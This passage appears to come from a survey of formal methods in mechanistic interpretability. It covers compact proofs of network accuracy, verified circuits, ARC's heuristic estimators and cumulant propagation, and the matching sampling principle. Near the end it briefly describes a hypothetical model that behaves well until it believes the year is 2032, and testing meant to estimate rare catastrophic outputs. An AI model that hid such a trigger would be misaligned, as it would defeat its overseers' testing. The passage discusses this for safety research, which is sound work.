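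Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of a, b and c. Replacing the scores with this sum lowered the loss. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, and removing all the other frequencies slightly improved performance.

None of this explains why gradient descent finds the algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks from the start of training until they have learned the algorithm. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that existing theory assumes waves are the right way to describe the weights, and tries to derive the waves from the training data instead.

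### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this algorithm the clock. They describe a second one, the pizza, that doesn't need to multiply the coordinates of a and b. It averages the two points:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum. These lines divide the disc like slices of a pizza. The angle is only half of w(a + b), but a network can double it with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy to build from two ReLU neurons, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The score for c becomes

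|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor weakens the score when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the network can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the factor is 0.62, 0.22 and 0.90 for the three frequencies. The right answer's total score drops from 3 to 1.75, and the best wrong answer's rises from −0.5 to 0.22. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In one network that adds modulo 59, a single circle gave the right answer for 33% of pairs and three circles for 91%.

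Zhong and colleagues found that a network's design influenced which algorithm it learned. Transformers mostly learned the clock when they had ordinary attention, which can multiply, and the pizza when their attention was fixed at a constant. Many learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

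In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute the apparent implication of these results that networks trained on the same task can learn different mechanisms. They studied all the neurons of one frequency together, in hundreds of networks and in the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Before the ReLU, each neuron's input is roughly cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′). The two shifts, φ and φ′, were nearly always equal in both kinds of transformer, and when they are equal, the neurons carry only the average of the two points. The supposed clock networks therefore also contained the pizza's disc. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side keep both points, which gives a shape in four dimensions, and the disc is a flattened version of that shape. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible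 but does not arise naturally.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds a common algorithm at a more abstract level. In both kinds of network, each group of neurons favours answers at roughly equal intervals, such as every fourth number, and the right answer is the only one that every group favours. So whether these networks share a mechanism depends partly on how detailed the description is. But researchers also disagreed about the facts, and the dispute lasted for years even though the network was small enough to run on every input.

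### From an explanation to a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation by how much it helps to prove that a network's accuracy exceeds some bound. Their proofs begin with a program C that reads a network's weights and outputs a number. A mathematical argument then shows that, for every network M of the same design,

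C(M) ≤ accuracy of M.

Running C on a particular network gives the bound, and the record of that run completes the proof. The record is much longer than the argument, so the number of steps in the run is a good measure of the proof's length.

Two kinds of proof give a lower bound on a network's accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network. One uses a program that always outputs 0, which makes the proof very short but the bound useless. The other runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof extremely long. A good explanation of the network makes it possible to prove a better bound in the same number of steps, or the same bound in fewer.

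The modular addition example shows how an explanation can shorten a proof. In the ideal algorithm, scores depend only on a + b − c, so the table for 3 + 5 has the same totals, in a different order, as the table for any other pair. Checking one pair therefore covers all 49. The right answer leads by 3.5, so if every score in the real network differs from the ideal by less than 1.75, all 49 answers are right. The hard part is proving that limit without running all 49 pairs.

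A false explanation cannot produce a false bound. If someone claims that a network uses the clock and it doesn't, the differences from the ideal will be large and the program will output a low bound. This test is stricter than a causal match, where a flexible enough translation can give a perfect score to an algorithm that the network doesn't use.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP. The about 17 million possible inputs are few enough to check in full, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and ran each on all 151 networks. They also tested 604 networks that handled sequences of other lengths.

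The attention head in these networks gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to the attention they receive. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
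| Check the parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cheaper check of attention | 2 million | 31.6% |

The second proof uses the fact that an attention head computes a weighted average. If the network is correct on simple sequences such as (5, 5, 60, 33) and (20, 20, 60, 33), it must also be correct on (5, 20, 60, 33). This cuts the computation by a factor of four million and lowers the bound on accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third proof needs about a sixteenth as many operations as the second, but the bound drops by another 25 points.

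Much of that loss comes from considering each part's worst case separately. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10y to a score and another contributes z − 10y, where y is 0 or 1 and z is −1 or 1. The total is z, so it is never below −1. Taken separately, the first part is at least 0 and the second is at least −11, which gives a lower bound of −11. The total could reach −11 only if y were 0 in the first part and 1 in the second. If we know that the second part depends mainly on y, we can move its average, −10y, into the first part. The two terms cancel and the bound becomes −1, which is exact. In the transformers, this trick raised the accuracy that the third proof could establish from 35% to 70%.

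For each proof, Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers someone who accepted the explanation behind it would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour. The count fell from about a billion for running the network on every input to about 16,000 for the second proof and 8,000 for the third. Shorter proofs therefore tended to use more understanding. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, though the relationship was loose.

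### How small errors add up

A trained network never matches an explanation exactly. The differences look like noise, and in these transformers they barely affect the answers. Proving this is difficult because a proof that uses only the size of each error must allow for the worst combination. For example, 10,000 errors of size 0.01 add up to 100 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 1 if their signs are random.

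In the transformers, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Each matrix is close to a very simple one, and so is their product. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the approximation errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the product's error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. This made the accuracy bound trivial. They could avoid the problem by multiplying out the matrices, but a short proof is supposed to save that work.

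More layers make the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which extends the approach to a small language model, limits the error ε after layer l by

ε(l) ≤ K(l)·ε(l − 1) + e(l),

where K(l) is the most that layer l can magnify a difference and e(l) is the new error that the layer adds. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the limit is about 10 after ten layers and about 10,500 after twenty. The real error may stay tiny throughout.

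Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. The no-coincidence principle doesn't imply that one exists, because we would expect random errors to mostly cancel out by chance.

### Testing rival explanations

Compact proofs helped settle a disagreement about networks that combine the operations of a group. A group is a set of operations that we can carry out one after another and undo. Addition modulo p is one example, and the 120 ways of rearranging five objects are another. In the second case, the network receives two rearrangements and has to output the result of doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that such networks turn each operation into a matrix and multiply the matrices, much as the clock multiplies cosines and sines. Other researchers studied the same networks and proposed instead that each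 neuron sorts the rearrangements into classes.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer on this task and tried to turn the explanations into proofs. The explanation based on classes gave a bound of 0% for every network, and the one based on matrices did not explain the ReLU step.

Wu and colleagues then found structure that both accounts had missed. In the most common case, the matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of these vectors. The scores then depend only on how a proposed answer differs from the right one, as they do in modular addition. One run of the idealised network covers all 14,400 pairs of inputs, and the rest of the proof limits how far the real network can differ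 from the idealised one. The explanation also shows why, of two kinds of matrices with the same dimension, networks more often learn the kind that needs 25 neurons than the kind that needs 100.

The new proof established an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time that checking every input takes. It established nothing for roughly half of the networks. These failures identified networks that Wu and colleagues did not yet understand. When they examined those networks, they found that many lacked some of the 25 pairs or treated the pairs inconsistently.

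The earlier tests had not revealed these gaps. Supporters of the account based on classes had altered parts of the networks and observed effects that seemed to agree with it. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on a network for which that account could not be true, and the results went in the same direction. But they warn against reading too much into a bound of 0%, because someone has to turn the informal explanation into a proof, and if this is done badly, even a partly correct explanation can get a bound of 0%.

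### A layer that computes an integral

The modular addition networks also contained an unexplained step. Researchers had confirmed that the MLP in a pizza network doubles the angle, but only by running it on every pair of inputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how it does this. Each neuron has its own shift φ. Its activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)), apart from a factor that depends on a − b, and its effect on the score for c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). If the shifts are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates the integral

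∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

taken over a full turn. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle, and the rectangles together approximate the area under the curve.

The error of such an approximation depends on the gaps between the rectangles and the steepness of the curve, so Yip and colleagues could bound it for all inputs at once. In the network they studied most closely, they proved that the error was at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. The true error was 3% to 5%. The explanation seems to be right, but the proven bound is more than ten times the true error, mainly because the proof can't account for errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles. The proof also covers only one step of the computation, so it does not show that the network's answers are correct.

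Yip and colleagues found that the network partly makes up for the pizza's weakness. Most neurons also respond slightly to twice their main frequency, which raises the right answer's score when a and b are nearly opposite. As a result, the clock's formula explains 98% of the variation in the final scores, compared with 86% for the pizza's, so someone who looked only at the outputs could have picked the wrong algorithm.

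### Circuits with provable guarantees

Other researchers have used automatic verifiers, programs that prove limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply one to circuits in image-recognition networks. They require that for every input x in a chosen region,

‖circuit(x) − network(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where δ is a small tolerance. To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and ask the verifier how far the two outputs can differ. They can also require the circuit to keep working whatever values the discarded components might take on inputs from the region. Circuits that earlier methods had chosen by testing samples stopped matching the network after even the tiniest changes to the input.

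A circuit that is guaranteed to work may not be the only one or the smallest. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network with six components that compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂ and 0. The network combines their outputs with XOR, so the result is always x₂. The first three components form a circuit that fails if we remove any one of them, but it isn't the smallest, because the first component alone also gives x₂. The second and fourth together give x₂ too, though neither works alone. Hadad and colleagues define four degrees of minimality to distinguish such cases, and their simplest search methods guarantee only the weaker ones.

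The time that verification takes limits all such methods. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that verification problems are NP-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with network size in the worst cases. They speed up a related task by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, built so that a guarantee for it also holds for the original.

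### Proofs for language models

A person had to write each compact proof for small networks by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of several layers from one set of latents. On a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the method gives a useful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises where several features affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the features' total influence on a neuron. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, so better explanatory tools might reduce some of the error.

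In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) ask the more modest question of how far a sparse autoencoder or similar substitute can depart from the model it describes when words are replaced with synonyms. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for microbes, but a slight rewording activates features for workplace culture. For GPT-2, they proved fairly tight limits in the early layers but much looser ones in later layers, where a direct search for bad inputs confirmed that the mismatch was real. Retraining one autoencoder to make it easier to verify cut the proved limit by about 90%, but even then only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to remain among the strongest after a rewording. Part of the problem is that GPT-2 itself changes its prediction for 21% of single-word substitutions. The verifier also can't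 yet track the changes through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff had to analyze each layer separately.

### Whether proof is too strict

Requiring an explanation to yield a short, tight proof appears too strict, even for small networks. The account of the largest-of-four transformers and the integral account of the pizza networks both seem essentially correct, yet the shortest proofs based on them give bounds far from the truth. This requirement would reject accounts that describe the mechanism well and leave out only some harmless noise.

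Proof is more convincing as a test of explanations. A tight bound from a short proof is strong evidence for an explanation, and this test exposed gaps in explanations of group-operation networks that experiments had missed. A poor bound is harder to interpret, since it can mean that the explanation is wrong, that it was translated clumsily into a proof, or that nobody could prove the noise harmless. The third possibility becomes more likely with each added layer. Better automated provers could write the proofs, but they couldn't find a short proof if none exists.

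Accuracy bounds have two further limits that matter for the safety of large models. First, they require an exact statement of the right answer for every input. Such a statement is easy to write for the task of finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has written one for honesty or harmlessness. Second, a proof that a model is at least 95% accurate doesn't identify the inputs it may get wrong, so it can't rule out a disastrous failure on one input in a million. Ruling out such failures would require a much tighter bound than most of those researchers have proved for one-layer networks.

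Gross and colleagues suggest giving up certainty to deal with the noise. One could use heuristic arguments to estimate the typical effect of the errors, instead of allowing for their worst combination.

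## Explanation as an estimate made from the weights

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to turn heuristic arguments into a formal method. An explanation in their sense helps an algorithm estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, but guarantees nothing about the network.

### The presumption of independence

The method rests on one default assumption. If we know the averages of two quantities X and Y but nothing about how they are related, we estimate

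E[XY] ≈ E[X]·E[Y],

where E stands for the average. We keep this estimate until somebody points out a connection.

Among numbers around a billion, for example, about one in 21 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both should hold for about one x in 430. But a prime x of this size is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime. Christiano and colleagues report that all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%, to roughly one in 325. For x and x + 1, the estimate assuming independence is also one in 430, but the correction lowers it to zero because one of the two numbers is always even.

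An overlooked connection can therefore ruin an estimate that looked certain. A similar calculation gives a probability of 1 that some positive whole numbers satisfy a³ + b³ = c³, but none do. The calculation treats possible solutions as independent, but any large solution would have to come from a smaller one. For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, however, the calculation predicts infinitely many but very rare solutions. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, and Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988.

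These estimates are particularly weak on rare events. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 billiard balls that start on the left half of a frictionless table and move in random directions. If we presume that different balls are unrelated, we need to follow only the four numbers that describe one ball's position and velocity, instead of 60 for all the balls. We then estimate that after 20 seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be on either half. But if every ball starts out moving nearly parallel to the line between the halves, the balls may never cross it or collide. After a long time, this unlikely case accounts for most of the remaining bias towards the left, and the estimate leaves it out. The omission hardly affects the average, but it would matter to somebody who wanted the probability of a rare failure.

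In a neural network, the connections come from shared inputs. Suppose two neurons compute ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂), where z₁ and z₂ each follow the standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average of each neuron is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, so the presumption of independence gives

E[ReLU(z₁)·ReLU(z₂)] ≈ 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159.

This is correct if z₁ and z₂ are independent. If z₁ = z₂, the product is z₁² half the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.5. If z₁ = −z₂, one of the two neurons is always off and the product is always 0. The two averages alone can't distinguish these cases, but the weights can, because they determine how z₁ and z₂ depend on the network's inputs.

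### Estimators and arguments

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and decides whether the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues propose a counterpart for estimates, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π, and outputs a best guess, G(X | π). It always gives an answer, even without arguments, and revises that answer when it receives new arguments. It does not look for arguments itself. For a neural network, X might be the average output, and π would be arguments that point out the network's structure.

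In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, Gabriel Wu (2025) illustrates the role of arguments by estimating the number of completed sudoku grids, which is about 6.67 × 10²¹. Each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes must contain all nine digits. If we fill the 81 cells at random and assume these 27 conditions are independent, we estimate that there are about 0.00003 valid grids. If we count exactly the ways to fill the nine boxes correctly, and assume independence only for the rows and columns, the estimate rises to about 15,000.

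A better argument starts from a strip of three boxes side by side. There are about 9.5 × 10¹¹ ways to fill the strip so that its boxes and rows are all correct. If we use the exact count and assume only that correct rows and correct columns are independent once the boxes are correct, we get an estimate of 6.66 × 10²¹, which is within 0.3% of the true number. All three estimates assume independence somewhere, and their accuracy depends on how much structure the argument accounts for first.

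A correct argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1 and we know nothing more, so we estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, which is further from the new estimate than from the old one. Christiano and colleagues expect that somebody who searched for misleading arguments would usually find some, so we would also need to trust the process that supplies the arguments.

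### From means to cumulants

Christiano and colleagues build their method in three stages, using calculations that consist only of additions and multiplications. The first stage, mean propagation, keeps only the average of each intermediate value, adding the averages at each addition and multiplying them at each multiplication. For z², where z follows the standard bell curve, this gives 0 × 0 = 0. The true average is 1, and the estimate is wrong because it treats the two factors as independent when both are z.

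Covariance propagation also keeps the variance of each value and the covariance of each pair. The average of a product is then exactly

E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

which gives the correct answer of 1 for z².

Wu applies covariance propagation to MLPs by treating the activations in each layer as a joint bell curve with averages μ and covariances Σ. Multiplying by a weight matrix A and adding biases b turns these into Aμ + b and AΣAᵀ, with no approximation. If a neuron's input has average m and standard deviation σ, its average after the ReLU is

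m·Φ(m/σ) + σ·φ(m/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve below that point. For m = 0 and σ = 1, this is the 0.399 from before.

The covariances after a ReLU are harder to calculate. For two neurons whose inputs follow a joint bell curve with averages of 0, variances of 1 and a covariance of ρ, there is a formula:

E[ReLU(z₁)·ReLU(z₂)] = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / 2π,

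where π is the number 3.14…, not the advice. When the averages aren't zero, no simple formula exists. Wu prefers to compute the answer numerically, which he expects to be both more accurate and more efficient. The alternative is to apply the ReLU to one neuron at a time and return to a bell curve after each, which needs only simple formulas. The table compares the results for the two neurons.

| Relation between the inputs | Independence presumed | Covariance tracked, one neuron at a time | Covariance tracked, both neurons together |
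|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| z₁ = z₂ (ρ = 1) | 0.159 | 0.409 | 0.5 |
| z₁ = −z₂ (ρ = −1) | 0.159 | −0.091 | 0 |

The last column is exact. Treating one neuron at a time corrects part of each error, but one of the resulting estimates is negative, which is impossible for a product of two ReLUs.

Covariance propagation still treats activations as if they followed a bell curve after a ReLU has cut off their negative side. When z₁ = −z₂, for example, the two neurons' outputs add up to |z₁|. The method gets the average (0.80) and variance (0.36) of this sum right. But if a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(|z₁| − 2), the method estimates its average as 0.005 instead of 0.017, because values above 2 are about twice as common as a bell curve would predict.

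Cumulants capture what averages and covariances leave out. The first cumulant of a quantity is its average, and the second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z measures a relation among all three that no pair of them shows:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

Let X and Y be independent coin flips worth 1 or −1, and let Z = XY. Any two of the three variables are independent, so each variable has average 0 and each pair has covariance 0. But XYZ is always 1, so its average and the third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z are also 1. Covariance propagation would estimate the average of XYZ as 0.

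The third stage, cumulant propagation, tracks higher-order cumulants and assumes that any it doesn't track are zero. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 averages, about 500,000 variances and covariances, and 167 million third-order cumulants, so tracking all of them soon takes too much computation. The advice π can therefore be a list of the cumulants worth tracking. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that low-order cumulants are enough to beat sampling on wide networks with random weights. It also reports that specific higher-order cumulants can matter much more in a trained network, which would probably need such advice.

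### Properties that conflict

An estimator is most useful for quantities that nobody can compute, and for those nobody can check its answers directly. Christiano and colleagues therefore list properties that any reasonable estimator should have. Besides ignoring arguments that are irrelevant or repeated, it should satisfy:

- linearity: G(aX + bY | π) = a·G(X | π) + b·G(Y | π) for any constants a and b;
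- respect for proofs: if somebody has proved that X is at least 0, an argument based on the proof should keep the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all the properties they wanted. Cumulant propagation lacks only respect for proofs, and a small example shows why. Let X, Y and Z have averages of 0 and variances of 1, with Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9, and suppose nobody has computed Cov(X, Z). Then

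E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2·Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2·Cov(X, Z).

If we presume that the unknown covariance is 0, we get −1.2 as the average of a square.

Replacing every such negative estimate with 0 would violate linearity, which requires the estimate for the whole to equal the sum of the estimates for its parts, and that sum is still −1.2. We would also be assuming, for no reason, that the missing term exactly cancels the rest. It is more sensible to presume that X and Z are related only through Y. Their covariance is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate becomes 0.42.

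This repair does not extend to all higher-order cumulants. If X has an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a fourth-order cumulant of 100, and we assume its other cumulants are 0, the estimated average of (100X − X³)² is about −9,000, which is impossible for a square. The repair for covariances chooses the most random distribution that fits the known numbers, and no such distribution exists here. Christiano and colleagues believe that a better estimator probably exists, but they don't know of one that avoids these contradictions and runs in a reasonable time.

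Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the requirement that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable from the arguments it has already received. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without further information, each digit should average 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90, and with all 20 digits it reaches the true sum, 78. Before each proof, the best guess about the next estimate should be the current one. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is part of that set, the requirement is

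G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Probability theory has a similar rule for averages, called the law of iterated expectations. However, an estimator might satisfy the equation just by recognising questions about its own future output and answering them with its current estimate. We would then learn nothing about the quality of its other answers.

To avoid this, they also tried a test on a known collection of problems, which requires the estimator's errors to be uncorrelated with certain easily computed predictors. Suppose the quantity is 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are random with averages of 0. The estimate 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁, which can be predicted from c₁.

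This test caused problems in both cases they studied. For products of correlated quantities that follow a bell curve, they proved that computing a linear estimator that passes the test is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. The other case was the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of all products formed by taking one entry from each row and each column. An estimator that passed the test sometimes gave negative permanents for matrices of positive numbers, even though an obvious proof shows that these permanents are positive. A more natural estimator avoided that mistake but failed the test. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

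### What counts as mechanistic

Christiano, Neyman and Xu accept that sampling, which means running a network on random inputs and averaging the results, also fits their definition of a heuristic estimator. They want a narrower class of estimators, which they call deductive and the centre now usually calls mechanistic.

The network that outputs 1 on all of its hundred tested inputs shows the intended difference. The centre's default estimate for this network is 0, and the tests raise it only to 100/2ⁿ. Wu prefers a default of ½ for a network that outputs only 0 or 1, which the tests raise to ½ + 50/2ⁿ. In both versions, the tests replace a hundred guesses with known values but don't change the guesses about all other inputs.

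In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center gives an example from number theory. The sign λ(i) is 1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average sign S of the numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion. Suppose we work out the first eight signs. The numbers 1, 4 and 6 have sign 1, and 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 have sign −1, so the signs add up to −2. Sampling would put S at −2/8, or −0.25. The mechanistic estimate starts from 0 and changes only by what we have learned, which gives −2/2³⁰, or about −0.000000002. (The post makes each number's effect on the estimate half as large as this, which does not fit its own formula.)

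This estimate assumes that the two signs are equally common and that the signs of different numbers are independent. Winer says that mathematicians have proved the first assumption, and that the second is unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis implies that the signs cancel almost as well as coin flips would, in the sense that for any ε above 0, the sum of the signs up to N grows no faster than N^(1/2 + ε). The sum of 2³⁰ coin flips worth 1 or −1 is typically about 33,000 in size, which would make S about 0.00003.

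Strong cancellation doesn't make the signs fully independent, however. The sign of a product is the product of the signs, so λ(2) and λ(3) determine λ(6). The Riemann hypothesis also doesn't settle whether neighbouring numbers tend to have the same sign. Cancellation is enough for estimating S if we check the numbers in order from 1, because the signs we haven't checked then nearly cancel too. It would not justify every other estimate that treats the signs as independent. Winer claims only that if the independence assumption fails, some argument exists that would correct the estimate.

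Randomness doesn't distinguish mechanistic estimation from sampling. Winer allows a mechanistic estimator to choose at random which numbers to check. Conversely, Christiano, Neyman and Xu point out that sampling could use a fixed list of random-looking inputs instead of random ones. This would remove chance from the procedure but explain no more than before.

They say that deductive estimates and sampling differ in the direction of the reasoning. A network's weights give it certain structural properties, and those properties lead to its outputs. A deductive estimate follows the same order, from the weights to the properties and then to the outputs. Someone who samples starts from a few outputs and infers that some property must be producing them, without finding out which. Sampling would work equally well on a program scrambled so that nobody could understand it.

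### A term without a definition

An exact definition of explanation requires an exact definition of "mechanistic", and the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it has no formal definition of the word. Winer describes the closest thing to one, a rule against assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the network, its individual neurons and anything constructed from them, however complicated.

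Applied strictly, the rule excludes some of the centre's own examples. In the example of the three rare conditions, the estimator still measures each condition by sampling. Wu, who did most of his work as a visiting researcher at the centre, accepts random sampling for the covariance of two neurons after a ReLU. He reasons that with only two variables, the samples can cover nearly all the possibilities, but he doesn't say how many variables would be too many. The rule also allows some useless explanations. Checking every possible input counts as deductive, so the centre needs a separate measure of quality, such as surprise accounting, to reject it as an explanation.

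In Winer's second description, a mechanistic method breaks a network into simple, independent pieces, so that they can't combine to produce behaviour that none of them shows alone. He considers this a weaker property than the first, and it depends on an informal notion of independence.

The Alignment Research Center's main conjecture is that mechanistic estimates can always be at least as accurate as sampling. The centre has not defined "mechanistic", but it says its researchers agree well enough about particular cases, and it describes the conjecture as "formal enough to guide our research". A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the conjecture might itself provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. It can't do so as it stands, because it requires the estimator to be mechanistic. Without that requirement, sampling would satisfy the conjecture trivially.

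The answer is reasonable for specific algorithms. Nobody disputes that covariance propagation with exact formulas is mechanistic, and researchers can measure its accuracy without defining "mechanistic". The answer is less satisfactory for the general claim that every network has a mechanistic explanation. Refuting that claim requires showing that some network has no mechanistic estimator that works, which requires knowing exactly which estimators count as mechanistic.

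## The standard of doing as well as sampling

Until 2025, the Alignment Research Center worked on mechanistic estimates without a standard for when one was good enough. Jacob Hilton of the centre recalls in *Low probability estimation* that it had formal requirements for explanations, based on bits of surprise, but struggled to say why any particular one was necessary. The centre then settled on a test with a clearer purpose. An explanation should let researchers estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same computation.

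Sampling is a demanding standard because it works on any network, however complicated. Safety testing would also otherwise rely on it. The centre imagines a detector that labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. A search looks for kinds of input that make catastrophes more likely, while training adjusts the model to make them less likely on those inputs. Both steps need an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, even when catastrophes are too rare to appear in samples.

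Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers might fail to forge a convincing newspaper from 2032, but they could describe a wide range of possible ones, with the president's name and other details chosen at random. If a few of these would convince the model, a good enough estimate would show that the probability of catastrophe is above zero, even if nobody found a convincing one.

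### Stating the principle

The centre calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle. Let M be an architecture, θ its weights and M_θ(x) its output on a random input x. In the first version, every architecture M has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights θ has advice π, no longer than a constant times θ, such that for every tolerance ε above 0:

- G takes at most a constant times as long as 1/ε² runs of the network;
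- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε²·Var[M_θ(x)];
- G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. The average of N random outputs has an expected squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of the output and N is 1/ε². A tolerance of ε = 0.01 therefore requires 10,000 runs. If the network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 0.25 and the typical error is 0.005. The same estimator must work for every network with the architecture, and the same advice must work for every tolerance.

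The centre limits the length of the advice partly because it wants to learn the advice alongside the weights. It also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence if an object's structure were much larger than the object itself.

This version is too easy to satisfy. The advice can be the average output itself, say 0.42, which the estimator then returns. Only the third condition could rule this out, but it relies on the term "mechanistic", which nobody has defined.

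The centre's remedy is to ask about many averages instead of one. The network now receives a random context c as well as x, and G has to estimate the average over x for the given c. In chess, for example, c could be a position and x the random choices that the players make from there on. The advice may depend on the weights but not on c, and the accuracy condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε²·E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

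If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ answers, far too many to list in the advice. But the remedy fails when there are few contexts. If c has only ten bits, there are 1,024 answers, which would easily fit in the advice for a network with a million weights, so the undefined third condition would again have to exclude the list.

The condition applies to the average over contexts c because c could itself be a program that the network runs, and advice that doesn't depend on c can't help with the hardest programs. The estimator may therefore be badly wrong about some contexts if they are rare enough.

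Another version removes ε by setting it to 1, so G has to match the error of a single run in about the time that run takes. Let M′ be an architecture that runs M on m random inputs and averages the outputs. One run of M′ takes m times as long as a run of M and has variance Var/m, so matching one run of M′ means matching m runs of M. If a single estimator works for every m, the version with ε follows.

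### How much structure can help

The detector with three independent one-in-a-million conditions shows how much a method could improve on sampling. In Hilton's example, the three conditions might be that three neurons each respond to a different detail of the newspaper.

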